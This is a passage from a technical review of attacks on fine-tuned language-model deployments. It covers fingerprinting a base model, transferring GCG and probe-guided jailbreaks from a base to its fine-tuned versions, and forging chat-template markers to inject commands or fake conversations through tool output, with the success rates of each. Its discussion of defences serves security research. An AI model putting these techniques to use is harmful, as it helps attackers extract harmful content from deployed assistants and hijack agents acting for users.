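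Two of LLMmap's creators later worked on a harder version of the problem, in which the investigator can't talk to the model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to identify the model driving an AI agent that was attacking a computer. Here the target fingerprints the attacker, but anyone whose server an agent visits could collect the same kind of evidence. They set up decoy servers holding fake credentials. To get the credentials, the agent had to write text such as a log entry or a risk assessment, and the server also required it to name its model as part of the connection procedure.

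They tested fifteen recent models on the two decoys that collected both kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | First decoy | Second decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only, task not seen in training | 36% | 54% |
| Writing only, surrounding software not seen in training | 41% | 51% |
| Name if usable, otherwise writing | 90–91% | 92% |

Most of the success therefore came from agents giving their own name. This seems to reverse the 2024 result, but it depended heavily on how the agents were asked. In a side experiment with five models, agents gave their true name in 14 of 15 runs when asked through the required field, but in none of 30 runs when an injected instruction told them to report it. They recognised the instruction as a prompt injection every time. The three LLMmap probes that tell the model to ignore its instructions may therefore be less effective, although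 those arrive as a user's message, not in text from a server.

The declared names also needed filtering. Across all the decoys that prompted for a name, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues ignored names on a list of common false ones and took the first remaining name, which was right in 89% of runs. Without the filter, the first name would have been right in 76%.

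A model's writing alone does not reliably identify the exact model, but a single random guess among fifteen would be right only 7% of the time. The true model was among the classifier's top three in 54% to 78% of runs, depending on the decoy and the test. Someone preparing an attack on downloaded copies can try all three.

Writing is also harder to disguise than a name. In a further test, six models had system prompts instructing them to give a false name, and they did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%. These writing figures can't be compared directly with the table's, because this test covered only six of the fifteen models and a single task. A false name in the system prompt therefore gives a deployer little protection against anyone who studies the text.

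In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers can also reveal the software and hardware running it, because these cause tiny numerical differences that can change the words of an answer. They consider this leak fundamentally hard to prevent, since a deployer would have to eliminate numerical differences between hardware and software systems. The leak could matter for attacks such as prefill, where Do found that success depended on which service ran the model.

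### Version, family and base

LLMmap can often identify the exact version of the model behind an application. Its closed-set classifier correctly identified each of two Phi-3-medium models with different context lengths at least 95% of the time.

Identifying a model's family is easier than identifying the exact model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe a tool called Trace, which identified the right family in 98% of sessions from the commands an attacking agent typed, though it had only seven candidates, each from a different family. When LLMmap misidentified a newer model that had related models in its database, it usually chose one of those. Knowing the family may be enough for an attacker who wants to look up documentation, but a gradient search on a local copy requires a particular set of weights.

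The bicycle shop uses a fine-tuned model, and the attacker needs to identify its base. LLMmap's 42 models include several fine-tuned versions, but the classifier learned to recognize each one from that model's answers. Nobody outside the shop has a copy of the shop's model to train the classifier with, so the attacker has to hope that the closest signature in the database belongs to its base.

LLMmap could probably sometimes identify the base of an unknown fine-tuned model. Its lowest closed-set accuracy was about 85%, on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused that model with Smaug, a version fine-tuned by Abacus AI. The similarity that makes the exact version hard to identify could help someone find the base of an unknown model.

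Pasquini and colleagues also measured how far five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had moved from the base model's signature. The closest was an "abliterated" version, whose makers had removed its refusals and left most other behaviour unchanged. The furthest was UltraMedical, fine-tuned on medical data. It still refused the dangerous request, but in different words, and its answers named OpenAI as its developer. The shop's training on support conversations also changes the tone of every answer, so it might disguise the base in the same way. The experiment didn't measure how often the base would still have been the closest match, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the 95.3%.

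*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) likewise describes tracing a model's ancestry from its outputs as less reliable than tracing it with access to its weights. One response is to optimise probes that make a base model consistently prefer certain tokens, expecting its descendants to keep that preference. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, testing it on five base models and about 700 versions that had been trained further or compressed. The method is meant to determine whether one model derives from another, but an attacker could also use it to confirm a suspected base model.

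### A base model found in network traffic

The best-known recent case of an undisclosed base model came to light without fingerprinting. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that a developer who goes by Fynn routed the program's traffic through a server on his own machine and read the requests it sent. One request contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

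Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder said leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the next version, describes the training method from Cursor's later paper. The company took the public weights, trained them further on a large amount of code and then applied reinforcement learning.

Identifying this base from the model's behaviour might have been difficult. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says it was a quarter of the pretraining. Either way, Cursor had done far more additional training than the bicycle shop would. The identifier still revealed the base, and an attacker could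 have read it as easily as Fynn did. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

### Hiding the fingerprint

A deployer who has closed such leaks could try to withhold the most revealing answers. Pasquini and colleagues tested a filter that looked for model names, company names and stock refusal phrases, and replaced those answers with either a fixed sentence or another model's reply. Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the second worked better. But when the researchers switched to probes that didn't trigger the filter, accuracy returned to roughly its original level. Extending the filter to every kind of revealing answer would make the assistant useless for much of its work, because even answers to ordinary requests can reveal the model if there are enough of them.

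Kurian and colleagues instead had a second model, picked at random from their pool, reword every answer and remove identifying details. Without this defence, LLMmap identified each of nine models in at least 90% of attempts. The defence cut that rate to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, LLMmap was right 24.4% of the time with the best of seven versions of the rewriting instructions and 47.4% with the worst. In 15% to 20% of trials, LLMmap identified the rewriting model, so some of the protection came from replacing the first model's fingerprint with the second's.

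To measure how rewriting affected the quality of answers, Kurian and colleagues compared the original and rewritten versions by cosine similarity, the measure LLMmap uses to compare signatures. The averages were between 0.94 and 0.97, and the instructions that hid the model best scored 0.956. These scores mean the rewritten text said broadly the same thing, but they don't guarantee that the details survived. If the rewriting turned the bicycle shop's thirty-day returns period into thirteen days, the similarity would hardly change, but customers would get the wrong policy. The shop would also have to pay for a second model call on every answer, and customers would have to wait for it.

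The test used LLMmap without retraining it on rewritten answers. Other results suggest that rewriting leaves some of the fingerprint in place. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, trained a classifier to recognise twenty models from their English and Chinese text alone, and then altered the text. Polishing the wording reduced the classifier's F1 score, a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications, by 27.3%. Translation reduced it by 54.5%, while swapping in synonyms fooled the classifier less than 7% of the time. An attacker who suspected that the shop rewrote its answers could also train on rewritten text, by first running each candidate model's answers through a rewriting model, but Kurian and colleagues' figures don't cover this case.

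## Transferring jailbreaks from the base model to its fine-tuned versions

An attacker who has identified the bicycle shop's base model can prepare jailbreaks on a downloaded copy, but these are only useful if they also work on the fine-tuned assistant. Researchers say a jailbreak *transfers* when it works on both models, and most of their experiments on transfer use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) or a closely related method.

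### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. The method takes a request that the model would refuse, adds a string of tokens called a *suffix*, and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and an agreeable opening made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the search tries to minimise

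$$L(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(t_j \mid x \oplus s,\ t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Only the opening appears in the formula, for the same reason that prefill works: a model that has started to agree usually carries on.

The search is hard because a program can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel. It can only swap one token for another, and there are far too many combinations of twenty tokens to try them all. GCG uses the model's gradient to estimate, for each position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would lower $L$. These estimates are rough, since a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore picks some promising swaps at random, measures the true value of $L$ for each, keeps the best and repeats the process.

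GCG needs white-box access to the model it runs on, and it is slow. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), 500 rounds of GCG took about 12 hours on two data-centre processors. Tan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per prompt on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

### Transfer between unrelated models

GCG became well known because its suffixes also worked on models whose weights the researchers didn't have. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and found that they nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Suffixes optimized on two Vicuna models at once succeeded on 87.9% of requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

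Those numbers overstate how well a single suffix works on an unrelated model. One of the paper's measures, "GCG Ensemble", counts an attack as successful if at least one of several prompts works. Vicuna was also somewhat related to OpenAI's models, because its makers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

Other researchers soon had less success. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, suffixes made on Vicuna-7B lost much of their effect on other models. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) made suffixes with a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best earlier ones. Suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 3B raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 3B from 6.0% to 13.8%, but suffixes made on the Llama model itself did better. Transfer in the other direction was almost impossible to measure, because this version of Qwen had no instruction training and already answered 92.9%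 of the requests without a suffix.

A weak target can make transfer look better than it is. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether a suffix made for one request worked on a different request to the same model. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from searches of only ten steps succeeded 30% of the time, and suffixes from searches that had gone badly transferred best. The other models in the comparison were much more resistant, which fits with Mistral-7B having weaker safety training. If nearly any disturbance can make a model answer, then a suffix that transfers to it from another model is little evidence that the two models share a weakness.

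Suffixes from an unrelated model now rarely work against recent commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GCG to optimise prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, counting only those that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The injections worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7% for injections optimised over many tasks. Within the Qwen3 family, the rates were roughly 25% to 36%. Even on Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, 24.4% of the injections optimised for single tasks worked, as did 29.6% of those optimised for many.

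These Qwen models share a developer and much of their design, but the large one was not fine-tuned from the small one. The shop's assistant was fine-tuned from its base model, so those two are more closely related than the Qwen models are.

### From eight bases to forty fine-tuned versions

Researchers had known since 2020 that inputs designed to fool a released image-recognition model were unusually good at fooling models fine-tuned from it. Tan and colleagues tested whether the same holds for jailbreaks. They used eight chat models with seven to thirteen billion parameters each: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2. They made five fine-tuned versions of each, two trained on general instructions, two on programming and one on school mathematics.

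The attacker had the base's weights and no-box access to the targets. Success meant a high *transfer success rate*,

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)\cdot J\big(f_{\text{ft}}(x_i)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ is the base model, $f_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned version and $J$ is the judge, as in the formula for ASR. Because a prompt has to work on both models, an attack's TSR can't be higher than its success rate on the base, and it can be low either because the search failed at home or because the prompts didn't travel.

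Figures from the first version of the paper, which covered four base models and appeared in December 2025, make it possible to roughly separate the two. GCG succeeded on 35 of 100 requests to Llama-2-7B. On average, about 24 of those 35 prompts also worked on a fine-tuned version, compared with only about one of the 65 that failed on the base. (This assumes that two of the paper's tables cover the same prompts, as they appear to.) An attacker can therefore use the downloaded copy to weed out prompts that aren't worth sending to the shop, and those that remain have a fair chance of working.

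### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Some prompts that worked on the base model failed on its fine-tuned versions, and Tan and colleagues looked for a way to predict which ones would transfer. They fed GCG prompts to the base model and recorded each layer's hidden state, or *representation*, which is the long list of numbers the layer produces as the model reads a prompt. They then trained a *linear probe* on each layer to separate the prompts that would transfer from those that wouldn't. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results.

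On Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 75% accurate from the middle layers on, compared with 50% for guessing on a balanced test. They were trained on some fine-tuned versions and tested on another, so they weren't just memorising one target. In the December version, where the training and test labels came from the same fine-tuned model, last-layer accuracy was between 84% and 92%.

The probes may have had an easier task than predicting transfer. In the December data, 175 of the 250 Llama-2-7B prompts counted as failures against the version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but 162 had already failed on the base model. A probe that could only detect which prompts work on the base model would therefore have got most of the labels right. A stricter test would use only prompts that worked on the base model.

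The weights of a linear probe point in a direction, and moving the hidden state that way makes the probe more confident of success. *Probe-Guided Projection* (PGP), the attack that Tan and colleagues built on this, searches for a suffix that moves the base's hidden state as far as possible along two such directions. In simplified form, for a single layer, it maximises

$$\big[h(x \oplus s) - h(x)\big]^{\top} u_{\text{success}} + \lambda\,\big[h(x \oplus s) - h(x)\big]^{\top} u_{\text{transfer}}$$

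where $h$ is the hidden state, $u_{\text{success}}$ comes from a probe for prompts that work on the base, $u_{\text{transfer}}$ comes from a probe for prompts that carry over, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The full method averages over several layers and several fine-tuned surrogates, which an attacker can often download ready-made.

The transfer term helped, though perhaps less than you would expect from the attack's name. Against one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2, the lowest value tested, to 0.8 increased the TSR from 56% to 66%. Using three surrogates instead of one raised the TSR from 59% to 67%. Including surrogates trained on the same kind of task as the target made no clear difference, so the attacker did not need to know what the shop's fine-tuning was for.

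A more accurate probe also didn't guarantee a better attack. Two curved classifiers predicted transfer slightly better than the linear one (81% and 83% versus 77%), but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 69% for attacks guided by the linear classifier. Tan and colleagues suspect that the curved classifiers distort the geometry that the search depends on.

### What knowing the base added

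Tan and colleagues compared PGP with many other attacks on three collections of forbidden requests. These are average TSRs, with each of the eight bases given equal weight:

| Attack | Weights the attacker had | AdvBench | HarmBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The target's | 49.8% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| GCG | The base's | 21.9% | 23.9% | 18.1% |
| GCG on two models together | Llama-2-7B's and Vicuna-7B's | 13.1% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
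| PGP | The base's | 75.9% | 73.6% | 82.7% |

The three GCG rows come closest to a fair test of how much the attacker's knowledge matters, because the search stays much the same while the source of its gradients changes. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was about 28 percentage points lower when the gradients came from the target's base model instead of the target itself. It fell another nine points when they came from two fixed models instead of the correct base.

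That last difference understates how much knowing the base helps, because one of the two fixed models, Llama-2-7B, is the right base for five of the forty targets. On those five, suffixes optimized on the pair succeeded more often than those optimized on the base alone (40.2% against 24.4%), perhaps because a suffix that has to work on two models depends less on the peculiarities of either. On the other 35 targets, GCG succeeds 21.5% of the time with the right base and 9.2% with the pair, so knowing the base adds 12 points, slightly more than doubling the success rate.

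The gain from knowing the right base also varied between bases. On versions of Llama-3-8B, the right base gave 12.4% and the pair gave 0.8%. On versions of DeepSeek-7B, the pair did slightly better, with 24.4% against 22.8%, so an attacker using this method would have gained nothing from fingerprinting a DeepSeek application.

Knowing the base model helps an attacker little if the search method makes poor use of it. Some methods that use no model at all came close to GCG run on the right base model. Translating the requests into other languages succeeded on 18.3% of HarmBench, compared with 23.9% for GCG, and on 19.1% of MaliciousInstruct, compared with 18.1%.

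PGP made much better use of the base model, and even beat GCG running on the target's own weights. PGP had less knowledge of the target in that comparison, so knowledge can't explain its lead. The lead comes partly from a stronger attack on the base itself, which would be just as useful to someone attacking that base directly. On AdvBench, PGP found a working prompt on the base for 94.5% of requests, compared with 48.0% for GCG. About 80% of PGP's working prompts also carried over, compared with a little under half of GCG's.

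### PGP with the wrong base

Tan and colleagues also ran PGP from the wrong base in both versions of their paper, and the results are hard to reconcile.

In the December version, Tan and colleagues attacked five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B with prompts prepared on six different models. Prompts prepared on the right base had TSRs between 54% and 69%. Those prepared on the five wrong bases never exceeded 4%, even when the wrong base was Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, which gave 1% to 4%. Tan and colleagues concluded that accurate knowledge of the base was essential. In the revised version, prompts from a wrong base often still succeed more than 60% of the time, while those from the right base average between 63% and 89%, depending on the model. An attacker who misidentified the base would therefore often succeed with the later attack, though the earlier one would have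 failed almost completely.

The change is probably due to the search method. The December version swapped tokens by following the gradient, as GCG does, while the revised version uses a mutation-based search similar to AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable text. The revised version's prompts score like ordinary language on an automatic measure of fluency, and many of the answers they get are in the voice of a character. A role-play scene that works on one chat model could well work on others with similar training, whereas a string of nonsense characters may work only because of one model's particular weights. If this explanation is right, improving the attack also made it less dependent on knowing the base model.

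The December version also compares PGP with GCG, which searches in a similar way but pursues a different objective. Across the four base models, PGP averaged 66% and GCG 18%. But PGP had two other advantages. Its search could stop as soon as a prompt worked on the target, so it used the target's answers. Its probes had also been trained on versions fine-tuned on the same five datasets as the targets.

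Tan and colleagues later found that PGP's average TSR rose from 69.6% to 79.4% when it could query the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B while training its probes. TAP, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's answers, reached 4% without knowing the base model. A stronger black-box attack might have narrowed that gap, but on these targets, having the base model helped much more than being able to query the fine-tuned one.

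### Whether fine-tuning had weakened the refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse, even when the new data is harmless. If that had happened here, almost any prompt might have worked on the fine-tuned versions, and a high TSR would be weak evidence of inheritance. Tan and colleagues therefore sent the AdvBench requests without any attack. The success rate was close to zero on both the base models and the fine-tuned versions, and exactly zero for the Llama 2 models.

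This rules out a collapse of the refusals, but a model can refuse every plain request and still be easier to jailbreak. There are hints of this in the results of attacks that don't use the base model. In the December version, PAIR, another attack that rewrites prompts in response to the target's answers, succeeded on 47% of requests to DeepSeek-7B and 67% of requests to its fine-tuned versions. On Gemma-7B the rate rose from 29% to 34%, and the Llama models resisted throughout. Fine-tuning seems to have made DeepSeek-7B easier to jailbreak, which may be why prompts from elsewhere worked as well on its fine-tuned versions as prompts from DeepSeek-7B itself.

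The success rates also depend on the judge, a language model built on Llama-2-13B. Two people checked 50 answers that it had counted as successes for PGP. They found 37 with specific harmful content, 13 that went along with the request but were vague or couched in role-play, and none that were gibberish. The checked answers came from a target with a TSR of 69%, so the rate for specific harmful content would be about 51%. The check covered only PGP, and the share for GCG could be higher or lower.

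### Why the weaknesses survive

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only as much as needed to fit the new data. Tan and colleagues trained their versions in small steps, with a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Training on programming or arithmetic examples is unlikely to change much about how the model handles a request for malware. The model's refusals survived this training almost intact, so it's not surprising that the weaknesses in them did too.

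*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It measured transfer between all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models. To compare two models, it gave both the same texts and checked whether texts with similar hidden states in one also had similar hidden states in the other. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on the first predicted whether it would work on the second. No pair with high similarity had low transfer. A base model and its fine-tuned version should be among the most similar pairs.

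Similarity between models predicted successful transfer more reliably than dissimilarity predicted failure, since strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred well between dissimilar models. This fits the revised PGP results, in which a strong attack from the wrong base model often still worked.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) narrows down which part of the representation is involved. Many chat models have a *refusal direction*, and their hidden states move along it when they are about to refuse. Suffixes that pushed the hidden state further away from refusal were more likely to transfer, and requests that lay further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. The second finding was supported by an experiment in which rewording requests to shift them forward or back along that direction changed the success rate as expected.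 If fine-tuning leaves the refusal direction roughly unchanged, a suffix that pushes against it in the base model should also do so in the shop's assistant.

Language models seem to differ from image models in where a fine-tuned version resembles its base. In image recognition, fine-tuning tends to leave the early layers unchanged, and some attacks target those layers. Tan and colleagues compared the weights of Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and found no group of layers that had clearly stayed the same. An attack borrowed from image recognition that relies on such layers never averaged more than 4% success in the December version. The probes' success in the later layers suggests that fine-tuning preserves a pattern in how the model represents prompts, even though it changes all the individual weights slightly.

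### Other ways of adapting a model

Many companies can't afford to retrain every weight, so they often use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, about 0.06% of the total in Tan and colleagues' set-up. PGP worked about as well on models adapted this way as on fully fine-tuned ones. This is expected, since LoRA leaves the base model's own weights unchanged.

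The weaknesses also persisted under *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), even though developers use this technique to teach refusals. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores highly. Tan and colleagues included the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which also limits how much a weakness can change. *Quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, didn't remove the weaknesses either.

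Mixing 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals into the fine-tuning data, as a deployer might, lowered PGP's average TSR only from 75.9% to 64.9%. *Circuit breakers*, a training method that disrupts the model's hidden states when it starts producing harmful content, reduced the average to 58.6%.

Fine-tuned models can also be combined. In *model merging*, someone averages or adds up the weight changes from several fine-tuned versions of one base to get a single model with all their skills. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, a paper that shares authors with *One Leak Away*, studied an attacker who knows the base but not which versions went into the merge or in what proportions. A merged model in their set-up has the weights

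$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights of the $k$-th fine-tuned version and $\alpha_k$ is its share in the mixture. The attack alternates between two steps. It improves the suffix against the current mixture, then changes the shares to find the mixture that resists the suffix best. A suffix that survives this should depend on what all the mixtures have in common, which is mostly the base.

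To test this, Zhe and colleagues prepared suffixes on mixtures of three fine-tuned versions and tried them on mixtures of the remaining two. They report consistently high transfer, including against existing defences. Every model in the mixtures had its safety training intact, so the transfer can't be blamed on a single unsafe model. Their version of the TSR doesn't require a prompt to work on the source model first, so it measures something slightly different from the TSR in *One Leak Away*.

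### Larger models and commercial products

Most of this evidence comes from small models that were no longer new when they were tested. Tan and colleagues also tested PGP on a wider range of sizes. Its success rate averaged 78% to 80% on fine-tuned versions of two models with one to two billion parameters, 59% on those of Llama-2-70B and 55% on those of Llama-3-70B. The weaknesses therefore persisted in models ten times the size of the main ones, though the attack succeeded less often. Because of the cost, they adapted the 70-billion-parameter models only with LoRA, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give a different result.

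The amount of fine-tuning may matter more than the size of the model. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only lightly, and within that range, changing the learning rate, the number of passes or the difficulty of the reasoning tasks made little difference to the TSR. Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5, went through far more additional training than any of the models they tested, so a jailbreak prepared on Kimi K2.5 might fail on it even though the base model is known. The shop's fine-tuning on a few thousand support conversations is much closer to what they tested.

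None of these studies attacked a commercial product built on open weights. The fine-tuned versions had no system prompt written for a business, no guardrail and no company monitoring the logs. A filter that rejects strange-looking text would probably stop many GCG suffixes, but in Tan and colleagues' test, such a filter stopped none of the successful PGP prompts because they read too much like normal language. A guardrail that examines the answers would not depend on how the prompt reads, since harmful content is recognisable however the attacker obtained it.

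The transfer experiment between Qwen3 siblings is still the closest thing to a test on current models. Its transfer rates of about a quarter are similar to GCG's results with the right base model, but this may be a coincidence. The experiment used prompt injections, counted only those that had worked on the source model, and included no fine-tuned descendants.

### Changing the base in secret

If knowing the base helps an attacker, a deployer could try to start from a base that nobody else has. Tan and colleagues propose a cheap way of doing this, called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the shop's engineers would reorder some of the base's internal components and rescale some of its weights according to a secret key. They make each change in matching pairs that cancel out. If one matrix of weights $V$ feeds into another matrix $W$, they replace $V$ with $VB$ and $W$ with $B^{-1}W$, and the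 product stays the same:

$$(VB)(B^{-1}W) = VW$$

The altered base model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, but after fine-tuning, PGP's TSR was far lower. It fell from 69.6% to 18.2% on Llama-2-7B and from 75.9% to 26.1% over all eight base models.

This result is puzzling. If the altered base gives the same answers as the public copy, every jailbreak that works on the public copy must also work on the altered base, so any protection must arise during fine-tuning.

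Reordering a network's components before fine-tuning produces the same fine-tuned network with its components in the new order, apart from small random differences. Rescaling its weights can change the result, as a toy model with two weights shows. Suppose the model's output is $v \times w$, with $v = w = 1$. Multiplying $v$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves the output at 1. But in one small step of ordinary gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to the size of the other, so the output moves about fifty times as far as it would have from the original weights. Common optimisers would shrink this difference without removing it.

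PGP-Guard may therefore work by sending the fine-tuned model further from the base, or in a different direction. That would explain how models that give identical answers before fine-tuning can have different weaknesses after it. But Tan and colleagues didn't test reordering and rescaling separately, and their finding that PGP tolerates different learning rates suggests that faster training alone isn't enough to protect the model. Two further experiments would help. One would rescale the weights without reordering them. The other would leave the weights unchanged but train each group at the learning rate that rescaling would have produced. If the second worked as well as PGP-Guard, the key wouldn't need to be secret, because the protection would come from an unusual way of training.

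The existing test with guessed keys gives slight support to that. Tan and colleagues let an attacker alter copies of the base with random keys, fine-tune them and use them as surrogates. The best of ten guesses reached between 22% and 25% on the versions of Llama-2-7B, not much above the 18.2% average without guessing. This shows that a wrong key doesn't help the attacker much, but without a test of the right key, nobody can say how much of the protection depends on secrecy. Tan and colleagues accept that someone with the protected model's weights could probably approximate the key, but a customer of the shop wouldn't have those weights.

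In their tests, PGP-Guard had little effect on the model's usefulness to honest users. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with PGP-Guard and 28.3% without, and the share of syntactically valid code fell by three to four percentage points on two programming datasets. But if fine-tuning does move the model further from its base, the shop should also check that the assistant still refuses plain harmful requests, because tests of mathematics and code don't measure that.

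## Exploiting the base model's chat template and tokenizer

Anyone can download the chat template and tokenizer that came with the bicycle shop's base model. A stranger can use the template to write a product review that the shop's assistant may mistake for a message from a customer, without a gradient search or a powerful computer.

### How a chat template works

A model reads everything as one long stream of tokens, so the software around it has to mark where each party's text begins and ends. An invented template for the shop might use these markers:

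| Marker | Whose text follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| §SHOP | The deployer's (the system prompt) | The rule that refunds end after thirty days |
| §CUSTOMER | The user's | A request to summarise the reviews of a lock |
| §TOOL | Whatever a tool returned | The reviews themselves |
| §ASSISTANT | The model's own | The summary |
| §END | Nobody's, since it closes the current part | |

Developers train models to give these parts different authority. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) describes the usual order, from most to least authority, as the system prompt, the user, the assistant's own earlier text, and tool output. The assistant should use the reviews after §TOOL as information and never follow instructions in them.

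A company that fine-tunes a model has good reason to keep the base model's template. The base model learned what each marker means from a great many conversations, and a few thousand support conversations might not reliably teach it new markers. Indirect evidence suggests that many models share a format. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, counted only 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But some of those 400 probably come from the same developer, so the count doesn't show how many fine-tuned versions kept their base model's format.

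The tokenizer turns text into numbers, one per token, and each marker, such as §CUSTOMER, has a number reserved for it. A stranger could post a review that contains the characters of §END and §CUSTOMER, followed by a request for a refund. If the shop's server converts those characters to the reserved numbers, the model receives the same input as if a customer had asked for the refund. A more careful server would encode the characters as ordinary text, which takes several tokens. As Zhan and colleagues point out, the logs show the same text either way.

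Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 downloadable tokenizers and found that, by default, every one converted a marker typed into a user's message to its reserved number. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM also converts markers in a tool's output this way.

A customer can also forge markers. *ChatBug* (2024) observed that the model has to follow the chat template's format but the user doesn't. After their request, a customer could type the assistant's marker and the start of a compliant reply, which would allow a prefill attack through an ordinary chat box.

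### Plain commands and forged turns

Chang and colleagues tested forged markers on nine models, six of which had published templates. The attacker controlled only one tool's output and didn't know the user's request or the system prompt. The tests used two sets of simulated tasks: InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a single poisoned response, and AgentDojo, which has agents carry out longer tasks.

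In the plain version, the injected text was an order to ignore earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's command. The template version had the same words inside the target's own markers, with the order posing as a system message and the command as the user's. A second pair of attacks replaced the command with an invented seven-turn conversation, in which the user explains why the action is necessary and the assistant agrees to it. These are average success rates on the six models with published templates:

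| Injected text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command, plain | 15.13% | 5.18% |
| Command, with the target's markers | 45.90% | 32.05% |
| Invented conversation, plain | 7.72% | 19.97% |
| Invented conversation, with the target's markers | 52.33% | 38.97% |

On InjecAgent, the plain conversation did worse than the plain command, even though it labelled each speaker in ordinary words. With real markers, the conversation was the strongest of the four attacks.

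The gain depended heavily on the model. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 went from 0.0% to 57.3%, but Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%, which could be chance. Grok-2's template uses the same separator for every role, followed by an ordinary word such as "System" or "Human", and Chang and colleagues suggest that such weak markers give a forged message little authority. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-2 gained 13.2 points on AgentDojo with the same markers. It was also the only model with such a template, so something else about it may be responsible.

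Some templates also have markers for the model's private reasoning and for its tool calls. Adding a forged tool call to the command raised the average on the other five models from 51.5% to 58.8% on InjecAgent and from 34.6% to 43.4% on AgentDojo. Part of the InjecAgent gain may come from knowing the tools, since the forged call named the actual tools there but mentioned only "certain tools" on AgentDojo.

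### The right template and the wrong one

An attacker who uses the target's own template differs from one who writes plain text in two ways: the text has a format, and the format is the right one. Chang and colleagues also tried every template on every model, which makes it possible to separate the two. In this table, the "other templates" columns are averages over the five or six templates that belong to different models:

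| Target | InjecAgent: plain | Other templates | Own template | AgentDojo: plain | Other templates | Own template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 24.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 57.2% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6% | 26.1% | 67.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 29.3% |
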